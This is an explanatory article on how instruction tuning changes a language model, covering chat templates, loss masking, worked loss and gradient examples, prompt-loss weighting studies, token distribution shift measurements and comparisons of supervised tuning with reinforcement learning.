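# How instruction tuning on requests and responses changes a language model

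## What a pretrained model does with a request

Instruction tuning is a stage in making a chat assistant. Developers take a language model that can continue any piece of text and train it further on pairs of requests and responses, after which it answers a request instead of continuing the text. Many papers call this supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The long training on general text that comes first is called pretraining, and a model that hasn't been tuned on requests and responses is called a base model.

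OpenAI reported that tuning its 2020 base model, GPT-3, to produce InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. For that reason, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) said the process "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to draw out with clever wording. Researchers have since argued about how far that description holds and what else tuning changes.

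### One token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of tokens. The model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to one and form a conditional distribution, meaning that they depend on the text so far. To produce writing, a program picks one token (either the most likely or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the model again.

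The probability of a whole continuation is the product of its steps. If x is the text so far and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens that follow, then

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose a pretrained model receives the text "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" followed by a line break. In this invented example, it assigns "Give" a probability of 0.05 as the next token. After "Give", the text looks like the start of a second request, so "me" gets 0.9, "a" 0.95, "recipe" 0.9 and "for" 0.98. Then "cake" gets 0.05, since many other dishes could follow. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 0.0019, or a 1 in 530 chance that the model continues with "Give me a recipe for cake".

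A particular recipe of 300 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability of about 10⁻²⁹. No single long text is likely under any model, tuned or not. The kind of text a model produces depends mostly on how it divides its probability over the first few tokens, because every later token is conditional on them.

Research in this field constantly uses two measures of such distributions, entropy and KL divergence, both given here in natural logarithms. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, a 90/10 split has 0.33, and certainty has zero. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero when they are equal. If a base model splits the next token 50/50 between two candidates and the tuned model splits it 90/10, the divergence of the tuned model from the base model is 0.37.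 Reversing the order gives 0.51, so a KL divergence figure means little unless the order is stated.

### What tends to follow a request on the web

Pretraining raises the probability of whatever token came next in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. So the base model's probabilities for what follows "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" reflect what follows such lines in that text. Sometimes a recipe follows. But the line might also appear in a list of chatbot prompts, followed by another request, or in a forum post whose writer goes on to mention a dinner party and a guest who can't eat eggs. It might also be a page's title, repeated as a heading. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this request as its example, with "Give me a recipe for cake" as the continuation that tuning should suppress.

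GPT-3 did the same thing in practice. When OpenAI gave it a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, the published output was four more requests of the same form, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at the company, attributed this to the model guessing at a pattern, as if the request were text on a random webpage. Axios, which reported his remark in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), described GPT-3 as explaining those theories to the child, but the published output contains no explanations. The product rule shows why such a list keeps going. After one extra "Explain…" line, the text contains two, which is better evidence of a list than one was, so a third becomes even more likely.

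*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes a few ways that base models respond to requests. A base model may repeat the question, write additional questions, add context around the question, or give an answer that is incoherent or not very helpful. The last pattern means that a base model's distribution does contain answers, but they share probability with every other plausible continuation.

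A list of requests can be an excellent prediction of a web page, and pretraining rewards only prediction, so it is a little unfair to call the other patterns failures. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a webpage is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. If they are right, changing the text before the request should help even without changing the model. When they put a short prefix of examples before each request to steer GPT-3 towards following instructions, human raters clearly preferred the results to GPT-3's output without it. The prefix turns the text into a document in which answers follow requests, so the likely continuation is an answer. Raters liked the instruction-tuned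 model's output even more, so the prefix gave only part of the improvement that instruction tuning did.

### Pairs of requests and responses

Instruction tuning changes the model rather than its prompt. The training data consists of pairs (x, y), where x is a request and y is a response that somebody considers good. For example, x might be "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" and y a text that begins "Tiramisu is made by". Training raises p(y | x), the probability of the response given the request, with fixed markers separating the two.

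According to Hewitt and colleagues, training on request-response pairs teaches a model to respond to a request instead of extending it as a pattern, and teaches it that texts like the response are desirable. This training has to shift some probability from continuations such as "Give me a recipe for cake" to ones such as "Tiramisu is made by". The pretrained and tuned models still assign probabilities to the same vocabulary after the same text, so researchers can compare them token by token.

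### Where the pairs came from

The first large sets of pairs of requests and responses were rewritten academic datasets. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment classification and reading comprehension, and wrote ten templates for each that stated the task in plain language. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative also yielded requests to write a review. They called the method instruction tuning and the resulting 137-billion-parameter model FLAN. FLAN did better than its base model on most kinds of task that were missing from the tuning data. It gained little on tasks that consisted of finishing a sentence, as one would expect if the base model's problem is that it treats requests as text to continue.

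T0, a smaller model with 11 billion parameters, followed a month later. For *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) crowdsourced templates from 36 contributors in eight countries, whom they encouraged to vary the wording. A template might turn a record with a premise, a hypothesis and a label into the question of whether the hypothesis is true if the premise is true, with "yes", "maybe" or "no" as the response.

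For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues collected about 13,000 requests for the supervised stage, some typed by customers into OpenAI's service and others written by contractors, and had the contractors write example responses. They also tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections, which had roughly a million examples each. Although these collections were nearly eighty times larger, the resulting models did slightly worse on customers' requests than the one tuned on the 13,000. The extra data did not make up for the wrong kind of request, though the test favoured the smaller set because its requests came from the same source as the test requests.

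Human-written responses are expensive, so researchers next had models write the data. For *Self-Instruct* (2022), researchers wrote 175 seed tasks and used a language model to generate many more. In 2023, a Stanford group used this approach to build Alpaca, tuning Meta's base model Llama on 52,000 request-response pairs, with responses from an OpenAI model. Hewitt and colleagues recall that Alpaca's ability to follow instructions was surprising at the time. Large synthetic datasets have since become the norm. According to Manning's textbook chapter *Instruction Fine-tuning*, around a million well-chosen requests are enough for a strong starting point, with diminishing returns beyond that.

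### A current recipe

Commercial laboratories publish little about their training data, so open projects give the best view of a modern training recipe. In November 2025, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (Ai2, 2025). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document every stage of the recipe in *Olmo 3*.

Pretraining ran to as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. Then came "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question answering, and 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. The midtraining mix contained request-and-response text on purpose, which already blurs the line between a base model and a tuned one. After that the recipe divides. One branch, Think, writes out its reasoning before it answers; the other, Instruct, answers directly. The Instruct branch has these stages:

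- Instruction tuning, on 2,152,112 requests with responses. For comparison, *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built on the Olmo models, lists 939,344 for the previous generation's smaller models.
- Preference optimisation, on 259,922 requests, each with a better and a worse response. The method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better response over the worse one.
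- Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and training reinforces those that score well. For mathematics and code the score can come from an automatic check of the result.

InstructGPT's training followed the same order in 2022, with demonstrations first, then comparisons between responses, then reinforcement learning. The Olmo team spent about 47 days training the base model for its 32-billion-parameter Think model and about nine days on the training that followed.

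Because Ettinger and colleagues tested the model after every stage, one can see which scores moved when. These are results for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model:

| Benchmark | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (obeying checkable constraints) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
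| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, judged by a model) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

After instruction tuning, the score for obeying explicit constraints is already close to its final value. The competition mathematics score rises to more than five times its level at that point by the end of training, and the chat score rises steeply with DPO and then loses some of that gain. Someone who compared only the base model with the released one could easily credit instruction tuning with mathematics gains that came two stages later.

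The training stages also differ in kind, so the same responses can have opposite effects depending on the stage that uses them. Ettinger and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Think model, using responses from a stronger model. Further supervised tuning on those responses lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same responses, each paired with a worse one from a much weaker model, raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9.

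Some older results come from models that had more than supervised instruction tuning. The best-known figure for InstructGPT, that raters preferred its output to GPT-3's 85% of the time, describes the final model after reinforcement learning. The model with supervised tuning alone ranked between the two. Lin and colleagues compared Meta's base model Llama-2 with Llama-2-chat, which had both supervised tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, though they added two pairs in which the second model had supervised tuning only. Even a checkpoint saved directly after instruction tuning can also reflect earlier tuning. The Olmo team started the Instruct branch from the Think model's supervised checkpoint, which had already trained on more than two million examples with written-out reasoning. In a test at the 7-billion-parameter size, starting from that checkpoint raised scores by 3.3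 points on average and left no trace of the reasoning format in the responses.

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers instruction-tune a base model themselves and apply no other tuning. Hewitt and colleagues did this with two 7-billion-parameter base models, using 1,030 request-response pairs.

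## How a request and its response become a training signal

Those 1,030 pairs and the two million in the Olmo 3 recipe all go through the same steps. Software wraps each pair in markers and splits it into tokens, the model assigns probabilities to them, and a formula turns the probabilities on the response into a single number, the loss. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss.

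### From a pair to a loss

The markers around the tiramisu request and its response come from a chat template, a fixed pattern that turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens. One marker opens the user's turn and another closes it. A third opens the assistant's turn, and an end token follows the response. Manning also describes a system role, whose text comes first and contains instructions that the user doesn't see.

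The markers matter because a tuned model still predicts the next token. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the guide to a widely used open-source library, stresses that all such models continue a sequence of tokens, whether or not they have had chat training. In use, the program sends the model a sequence that ends right after the marker for the assistant's turn, and the model continues it until it produces the end token. Hugging Face also warns that performance can suffer when special tokens are added twice, once by the template and once by the program that splits the text into tokens.

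During training the model predicts every token of the sequence in a single pass. Each prediction uses only the tokens before it, and those always come from the training example, even where the model would have written something else. Researchers call this teacher forcing. The model may assign a much higher probability to "Give" as the first token of the response, but it still predicts the second token as a continuation of "Tiramisu".

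The loss mask determines which of these predictions count toward the loss. Standard practice is to count the response and its end token, and to leave out the request, the template's markers, and padding (filler that brings examples to equal length). Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a common training program, gives the code for ignored positions as −100. In conversations with several turns, according to Manning, some developers train on only the last reply and others on every reply by the assistant.

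The training loss has to include the end token because the model stops by predicting it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* tells developers to match the end token to the one in their chat template, so that responses terminate correctly. An older edition also warned against using the same token for padding and for the end of a response. Software that excludes all padding from the loss would then exclude the real end token too, and the model might not learn to produce it.

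For N pairs of a request xᵢ and a response yᵢ, the loss is the mean of the negative log-probabilities:

L = −(1/N) × [log p(y₁ | x₁) + log p(y₂ | x₂) + … + log p(y_N | x_N)]

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Suppose a response has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.80, and an end token with a probability of 0.20. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69, 0.22 and 1.61, which add up to a loss of 4.83. Many programs divide the total loss by the number of counted tokens instead of the number of request-response pairs, which would give 1.21 here. Over a fixed dataset, this choice only rescales the loss, and a long response contributes more terms than a short one either way.

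### One step with invented numbers

To see what lowering the loss does, suppose the response can open in only three ways, each represented by a single token. We'll use invented probabilities of 0.60 for writing another request, 0.10 for starting the recipe and 0.30 for writing something else. The training example starts with the recipe, so the loss is −log 0.10, or 2.30.

A model doesn't store probabilities directly. It computes a score z for each token and converts the scores with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The loss is therefore

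−log p(recipe) = −z(recipe) + log(the sum of e^z over all openings)

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each score. For the recipe, it is the current probability minus one, and for each of the other openings, it is the current probability. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the general form of this result: the model's prediction minus the target. Here the gradient is (0.60, −0.90, 0.30). A step of size 1 subtracts it from the scores, and softmax turns the new scores back into probabilities.

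| Opening | Start | Gradient | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another request | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| The recipe | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Something else | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The loss falls from 2.30 to 1.18 and then to 0.58. Another request became a less likely continuation, even though nothing labeled it wrong, because the probabilities of the three continuations must add up to one. Its probability fell the most because it started as the highest.

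The push also weakens as the model improves. The recipe's part of the gradient goes from −0.90 to −0.69 after one step and −0.44 after two, and a token that already has a probability of 0.99 would get only −0.01. Many tokens in a recipe are easy to predict after the first words, so they contribute little.

Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, still object to giving every token the same weight. They argue that common phrases far outnumber the tokens on which correct reasoning depends, and so take up most of the training before the model has learned the rare ones. The formula partly limits this, because a phrase stops contributing once the model predicts it well. Their objection is strongest for short training runs.

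Real training changes the scores indirectly, by adjusting the weights the model uses to compute the scores for every text it processes. An update made for the tiramisu request therefore changes the scores after other requests too. Real training also takes much smaller steps, each averaged over a batch of examples.

### What the objective fixes

Imagine that a hundred people answer the tiramisu request, and that 70 open with the recipe while 30 first ask how many guests are coming. The data then has its own conditional distribution, q(y | x), with a 70/30 split. The average loss on this request separates into two parts:

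average of −log p(y | x) = entropy of q + KL(q ‖ p)

where KL(q ‖ p) is the average, over responses drawn from the data, of log q(y | x) − log p(y | x). The entropy part is 0.61 for a 70/30 split and depends only on the data, so training can't change it. All that training can reduce is the KL divergence, which reaches zero when the model also splits 70/30. A model that splits 50/50 has a loss of 0.69, and the excess of 0.08 is its KL divergence. Minimising the loss and minimising the divergence of the data's distribution from the model's are the same thing.

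Most tuning sets have only one response per request, so q puts all its probability on that response. The entropy of q is then zero, and the loss equals the KL divergence. A model would minimize this loss by giving probability 1 to each training response when shown its request. Developers stop training long before that point, often after a few passes through the data.

The average also covers only the requests in the tuning set. If the set has no request for a poem about tiramisu, that request adds no term to the loss, and two models with the same loss could respond to it in completely different ways. A tuned model's response depends on the pretrained weights, how other examples changed them, and how the network's computations for this request overlap with its computations for requests in the set. The loss doesn't determine how a model responds to requests outside the set, so experiments are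 needed to find out whether it follows them.

Training and use also differ within each response. With teacher forcing, the model only makes predictions after text that a person or another model wrote. In use, it continues its own text, and one odd token can lead to a passage unlike any in the training data. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Shen and colleagues argue that errors build up with length because the model never practises recovering from them. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a dataset can include responses that make a mistake and correct it.

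One way to try to preserve the model's other behaviour is to penalise divergence from the base model during training. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and LIMA, a curated set of 1,030 pairs. The penalty preserved the model's average on 18 standard benchmarks, at 49.26 against 49.32 for the base model. But it also kept the model so close to the base model that it didn't learn to answer. The model won 0.06% of chat comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 2.58% without the penalty and 0.01% for the base model.

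### How one response changes the probability of others

The effects of an update on other texts follow a pattern that researchers can partly predict. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, asked how training on one example, u, changes the model's predictions on another text, o. For a small step of size η, the change is approximately a product of three terms:

change in log p after o ≈ −η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

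G is the gradient from the worked example, the prediction minus the target, and it sets the size and direction of the change. K measures how similar the two texts are to the model, meaning how much a weight change that moves the scores after one also moves the scores after the other. A adjusts the result so the probabilities still add to one. The worked example is the simplest case, in which o and u are the same text and each score moves independently.

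Ren and Sutherland first illustrate this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 raises the probability of the label "4" for that image. It also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, which look similar, but has almost no effect on the predictions for images of a 0.

They then fine-tuned six language models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, each on 5,000 requests with a preferred response. Every 25 updates they measured the log-probability of various other responses to 500 of those requests. None of these other responses was a training target for the request in question, yet their probabilities followed distinct paths:

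- The training response itself became more likely throughout.
- Rephrased versions of it, a worse response to the same request and even an unrelated English sentence became slightly more likely at first, then less likely.
- Random strings of words, and the training response with its words shuffled, became less likely from the start.
- Responses to other requests in the training set kept becoming more likely, though more slowly than the right one.

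Ren and Sutherland attribute these paths to two opposing effects. Training on a response pulls up the probability of responses the model treats as similar, while the fixed total of probability pushes other responses down. Early on, the pull is strong enough to raise the rephrased versions. As the model gets better at predicting the training response, G shrinks and the pull weakens, so the rephrased versions become less likely. Word salad gets almost no pull because it is so unlike a normal response.

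The last path on the list is odd because it makes a model more likely to answer question A with the answer to question B. Training raises the probability of that response twice, once when the model trains on the right answer to A, because the two answers are similar, and once when it trains on question B with its own answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is one source of false answers after tuning. Responses can be similar in this sense without being similar in meaning. Their models treated all the responses written by ChatGPT as close to one another, even when the content was very different.

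The explanation fits the curves well, but it relies on an approximation for single small steps and assumes that the similarities stay roughly stable during training. The later decline appeared over several passes through a small dataset, so a single pass through a large one may end before the decline begins. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a 2026 paper on models that refuse harmless requests, avoids some of the complexity by applying the formula only to the first token of the response, which strongly affects the rest.

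Preference optimisation changes these dynamics, because a method such as DPO also lowers the probability of a rejected response. If the recipe, at 0.10, is the rejected response among the three invented openings, one step of size 1 in the opposite direction from before lowers it to 0.03. The step also lowers "something else" from 0.30 to 0.26, and all of the freed probability goes to "another request", which rises from 0.60 to 0.71. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. In their DPO runs, nearly every response that they tracked became less likely, while the log-probability of the model's own top choices rose from −113 to −63. Supervised tuning on responses does not single out a response to make less likely, so this effect arises in the later stage of preference optimisation.

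### Whether the request should count

Masking the request is a convention that some developers have not followed. Until January 2024, OpenAI's fine-tuning service had a setting for the weight of request tokens, 0.01 by default. OpenAI said this weight could stabilise training when responses were short.

Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning: Does Prompt Loss Matter?*, tested ten prompt-loss weights between 0 and 1 on two 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three versions of the Alpaca data. In one version, they had turned long responses into requests, so a typical example had about 180 tokens of request and 15 of response. The weight made a clear difference on this version, and their fitted curve for overall performance peaked at about 0.24. On tests that called for long answers, the best weight was close to 1 and the gain was around twenty percentage points. They found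 no significant effect on the other two versions, whose responses were longer than the requests.

The results didn't support OpenAI's explanation, however. Small weights on the request made the training loss fluctuate more, but they also kept the tuned model's parameters closer to their pretrained values. Huerta-Enochian and Ko concluded that counting the request acts as regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely.

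Shi and colleagues went further and proposed counting request tokens in full, leaving out only the template's markers. On a dataset with long requests and short responses, this raised the win rate on the first version of AlpacaEval from a very low 4.42% to 9.78%. With LIMA it made no difference (33.06% against 32.94%). They found larger gains with fewer training examples, and they too attribute the benefit to less overfitting. Models tuned on LIMA with the request included had a higher loss on the training responses, 1.45 against 1.37, but a lower one on responses from a different dataset, 1.17 against 1.32.

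*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, which gives requests and responses separate weights in the loss. It covers every combination of weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, except zero for both. With five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, that made 525 tuned models. The best combination for each model and dataset beat the standard loss by an average of 6.55% over five benchmarks. The gain was more than 10% for six of the fifteen model-dataset pairs and less than 5% for the other nine.

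That average overstates what a developer could expect. It compares the best of 35 settings, chosen after the scores were known, with one fixed setting from the same 35, so it could not have been negative. Chatterjee and colleagues also stress that the standard loss was not the best setting in any of the fifteen cases, but that would happen about 65% of the time if all 35 settings were equally good and the winner were random.

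Their results by benchmark favor masking more. Of the 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, 43 scored best with some weight on the request and 32 with none. Chance alone would have put about 11 in the second group. In those 32 cases, lowering the weight on the response only multiplies the whole loss by a constant. This leaves the ideal model unchanged and acts at most like a smaller training step, so a better score from a lower response weight has little to do with which tokens should count.

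The three studies also differ on when giving weight to the request in training helps. The two from 2024 found a benefit where responses were short, while Chatterjee and colleagues report that datasets with relatively long responses favoured a higher weight on the request. But their correlation of 0.5 comes from three datasets and means that one neighbouring pair was out of order. The 2024 experiments are better evidence because they deliberately varied the ratio of request and response lengths.

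Chatterjee and colleagues' most surprising models had no weight on the response at all. After training on the requests alone from Tülu 2, a large and varied dataset, models did better than their base versions on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. With the two smaller datasets, the gains were mainly on IFEval, the test of explicit constraints. Training on text that resembles requests evidently changes more than the ability to write requests. (The reverse experiment, response tuning, removes the requests and keeps the responses.)

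They also measured how tuning changed token probabilities, using examples from the Tülu 2 training data. Before tuning, the base models gave request tokens lower probabilities on average than response tokens. Tuning with the standard loss made request tokens even less likely, although the mask had excluded them from the loss. With the best separate weights for requests and responses, request tokens in the Llama and Gemma models became more likely, roughly matching the response tokens, which stayed about the same or became slightly less likely. For the Mistral model, the best request weight was zero, and the probabilities of its request tokens barely changed.

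The fall under the standard loss shows that training can change predictions the objective doesn't score, because all the predictions depend on the same weights. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that the fall harms the model's understanding of requests. Their measurements don't establish this, since a model can answer a question well without being able to predict its wording.

In Chatterjee and colleagues' experiments, standard tuning barely changed the average log-probability of response tokens in any family except Mistral, even though the loss is designed to raise it. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, the log-probability of a training response rose from about −130 to −90, but those models went through the same 5,000 examples several times, while Chatterjee and colleagues made one pass through 150,000. Averaging also hides changes at single tokens. If the probability of the opening of a 300-token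 response rises from 0.10 to 0.90, its log-probability rises by 2.2, which adds only 0.007 to the average per token. A change that small would be invisible in their plots, but the model would go from rarely answering the request to nearly always answering it.

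## Which next-token choices change

Researchers give the base and tuned models the same text and compare their next-token probabilities at each position. They call the difference the token distribution shift. Lin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, and several later groups adopted it.

### Ranking the tuned model's choices

The tuned model first writes a whole response by greedy decoding, which means taking the most likely token at every step. The researchers then give the base model the request and the response up to some position, and look up where the tuned model's next token falls in the base model's own ranking. They repeat this at every position and sort the positions into three groups:

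- Unshifted: the token is also the base model's first choice.
- Marginal: the token is the base model's second or third choice.
- Shifted: the token ranks below third, so the base model would be fairly unlikely to produce it.

Suppose the tuned model answers the tiramisu request with "Tiramisu is made by layering". At the first position, the context contains only the request, and the base model might rank "Tiramisu" tenth, behind "Give" and other ways to continue a web page, which would make this position shifted. At the second position, the context also includes "Tiramisu", and the base model may well rank "is" first.

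Across 1,000 requests, Lin and colleagues found that 77.7% of the tokens written by the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat were also the first choice of its base model, and 92.2% were among the base model's top three. In a 300-token response, about 233 tokens would be the base model's first choice (unshifted), 44 would be its second or third (marginal), and 23 would rank lower (shifted).

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues also compared two other pairs of about the same size, Llama-2 with Vicuna and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. They reported a shifted share of 5% to 7% for all three pairs. The 92.2% figure leaves 7.8%, slightly above that range. The study's project page, *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts* (2023), gives a range of 5% to 8% for what it calls stylistic tokens. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument.

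Of the three tuned models, only Llama-2-chat had reinforcement learning. The share of tokens that shifted was low in all three pairs of base and tuned models, and many of the same words shifted, so the pattern doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. But the commonly quoted figures of 77.7% and 92.2% come from Llama-2-chat, so they reflect the combined effect of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

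### The words that shift

The most frequently shifted tokens in all three pairs included "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To". Lin and colleagues call most such tokens stylistic. Some open a response politely ("Thank", "Hello", "Great"), and others set up a list ("Here", "including", "1"). "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", leads into a closing reminder. Others, such as "sorry", "apolog" and "Instead", appear in refusals and warnings.

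Most words that carry facts fell at unshifted positions, where the base model's first choice matched the tuned model's. In one response that gave "Chihuahua" as the answer, this was true of the breed's name and most of the details about its weight and length. This is decent evidence that the base model already had the knowledge before tuning. The evidence is stronger for the first mention of a fact than for later ones, because a base model can copy a name that is already in the text.

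A list of frequently shifted words favors words that recur across responses. "However" can appear in hundreds of responses, while a date or a surname may appear in only one. If tuning changed a different fact in each of 200 responses, none of those facts would make the list. The list also depends on the choice of requests. Of the 1,000 requests, 200 came from collections of malicious requests and attempts to provoke harmful output, which gave refusal words many chances to appear.

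Some of these "stylistic" words also affect more than style. Unlike replacing "Hello" with "Hi", starting with "sorry" instead of "Sure" after a request for help with a crime usually changes whether the user gets that help. In a factual example from Lin and colleagues, Mistral-Instruct was asked whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name and wrongly answered that it had not. Once a response to that question begins with "No", the rest will probably support the false answer.

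### Early and late positions

The base and tuned models differ most at the start of a response. Lin and colleagues found this with three measures taken at each position: the KL divergence between the models' next-token distributions, the base model's rank for the token the tuned model chose, and the probability the base model gave that token. After about the fifth token, the average rank was better than fifth, and by the end of the plotted range, the base model's probability was close to 1.

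The likely reason is that each new token is evidence about what kind of document this is, which is also why GPT-3 kept writing lists of requests. After a polite opening and a numbered first item, the text looks like an answer in list form, and a base model was trained on many of those. Without tuning, it can predict that "2" follows "1", or that an item about solar power will mention panels.

Part of the late agreement may come from the averaging, because only long responses have late positions, and long responses may contain more lists and other predictable material than short ones. Still, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, found the same decline when they compared an instruct model with a base model on mathematics and science problems. The share of positions where the models' first choices differed fell over the response and then stayed low. Within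 sentences, the differences were spread fairly evenly.

### What a small share of tokens can decide

Instruction tuning changes few next-token choices. Lin and colleagues take this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that knowledge and abilities come almost wholly from pretraining and that tuning selects a format for using them. The measurements fit that claim, but they would also fit a large change in behaviour.

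The 77.7% agreement between the models' first choices doesn't show how similar their full answers would be, mainly because the base model only continues text that the tuned model wrote. If the base model wrote the whole answer itself with greedy decoding, its text would diverge from the tuned model's at the first position where their first choices differ. If the 22.3% of positions where they differ were scattered at random, this would happen around the fourth or fifth token on average. Because those positions cluster at the start, it probably happens sooner. After that, the two models would be continuing different texts.

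As an extreme case, suppose a base model gives "Tiramisu" a probability of 0.01 as the first token of a 300-token recipe, ranking it well below third, and ranks each of the other 299 tokens first. Then 99.7% of positions are unshifted, but the base model would start this recipe only about once in a hundred tries.

Lin and colleagues note that an untuned model given the opening "Thank you for asking! The" can go on to answer fluently, and they conclude that the right prefix is enough to bring out knowledge from pretraining. That seems correct, and prompts can also get a base model to answer. But the tuned model writes its own opening without help, an ability the base model lacked.

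Comparing tokens by rank can also miss large changes in probability. Suppose both models rank the same 20 consecutive tokens first, but the base model gives each a probability of 0.8 and the tuned model 0.99. Every position counts as unshifted, yet with random sampling the base model will write this passage about 1% of the time and the tuned model about 82% of the time. Rank can also change when the probabilities barely do. If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the tuned model reverses them, the position counts as marginal, although the KL divergence between the two distributions is below 0.001.

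Even a few changed tokens may have a large effect on the rest of a response, just as a chess engine beats a club player because of the few positions where they would choose different moves. Researchers can test this directly by swapping individual tokens between two models and letting the text continue.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, ran such a test with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The reasoning behind the test also applies to instruction tuning, but the numbers don't, because these models had no supervised tuning. The base model wrote solutions to problems from AIME 2024. Wherever the base and trained models' next-token distributions differed by more than a set threshold, the program took that token from the trained model, then went back to the base model.

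Replacing about 38 of the base model's tokens per response (3.9%) with tokens from a version trained by SimpleRL, a fairly conservative recipe, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained model. Substituting about 29 tokens from the base model lowered the trained model's accuracy to 8%. With tokens from a stronger version, trained with a method called DAPO, it took about 280 substitutions per response (7.8%) to raise accuracy from 8% to over 44%. Accuracy changed gradually as substitutions increased, and even the first few had a measurable effect. The base model's replacement tokens mostly looked reasonable to a human reader, so how meaningful a token looks may be a poor guide to its importance.

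The same experiments show that comparing rankings can miss large changes in probability. Meng and colleagues looked only at positions where the two models' distributions differed substantially. At about 30% of these, the trained model's first choice was already the base model's first choice, so the method of Lin and colleagues would count them as unshifted. The trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three at over 80% of these positions for the DAPO version and over 90% for SimpleRL, even though training had multiplied accuracy by three or by five.

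### Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning from the same start

More recent studies compare supervised tuning and reinforcement learning starting from the same model, mostly using mathematics and reasoning problems. *The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applied the three-way ranking to models trained on reasoning problems derived from programming contests, using either supervised tuning or GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The first row below is the older Llama-2 comparison.

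| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat (supervised tuning, then reinforcement learning) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Supervised tuning on worked solutions | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

Supervised tuning changed the model's top-ranked next token at about a fifth of positions, and reinforcement learning changed it at about a twentieth. Yet on the two Qwen3 models in the study, reinforcement learning improved the average scores for general reasoning and mathematics more than supervised tuning did. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the mathematics average rose from 64.2 to 69.0 with reinforcement learning and to 65.0 with supervised tuning. So the share of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much a model has improved.

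The close match between the first two rows is probably a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues call their starting points base models, but the names (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1) match released models that had already been tuned. If those are the models they used, their percentages measure further training on top of instruction tuning. Supervised tuning also used a learning rate five times as high as reinforcement learning, which included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

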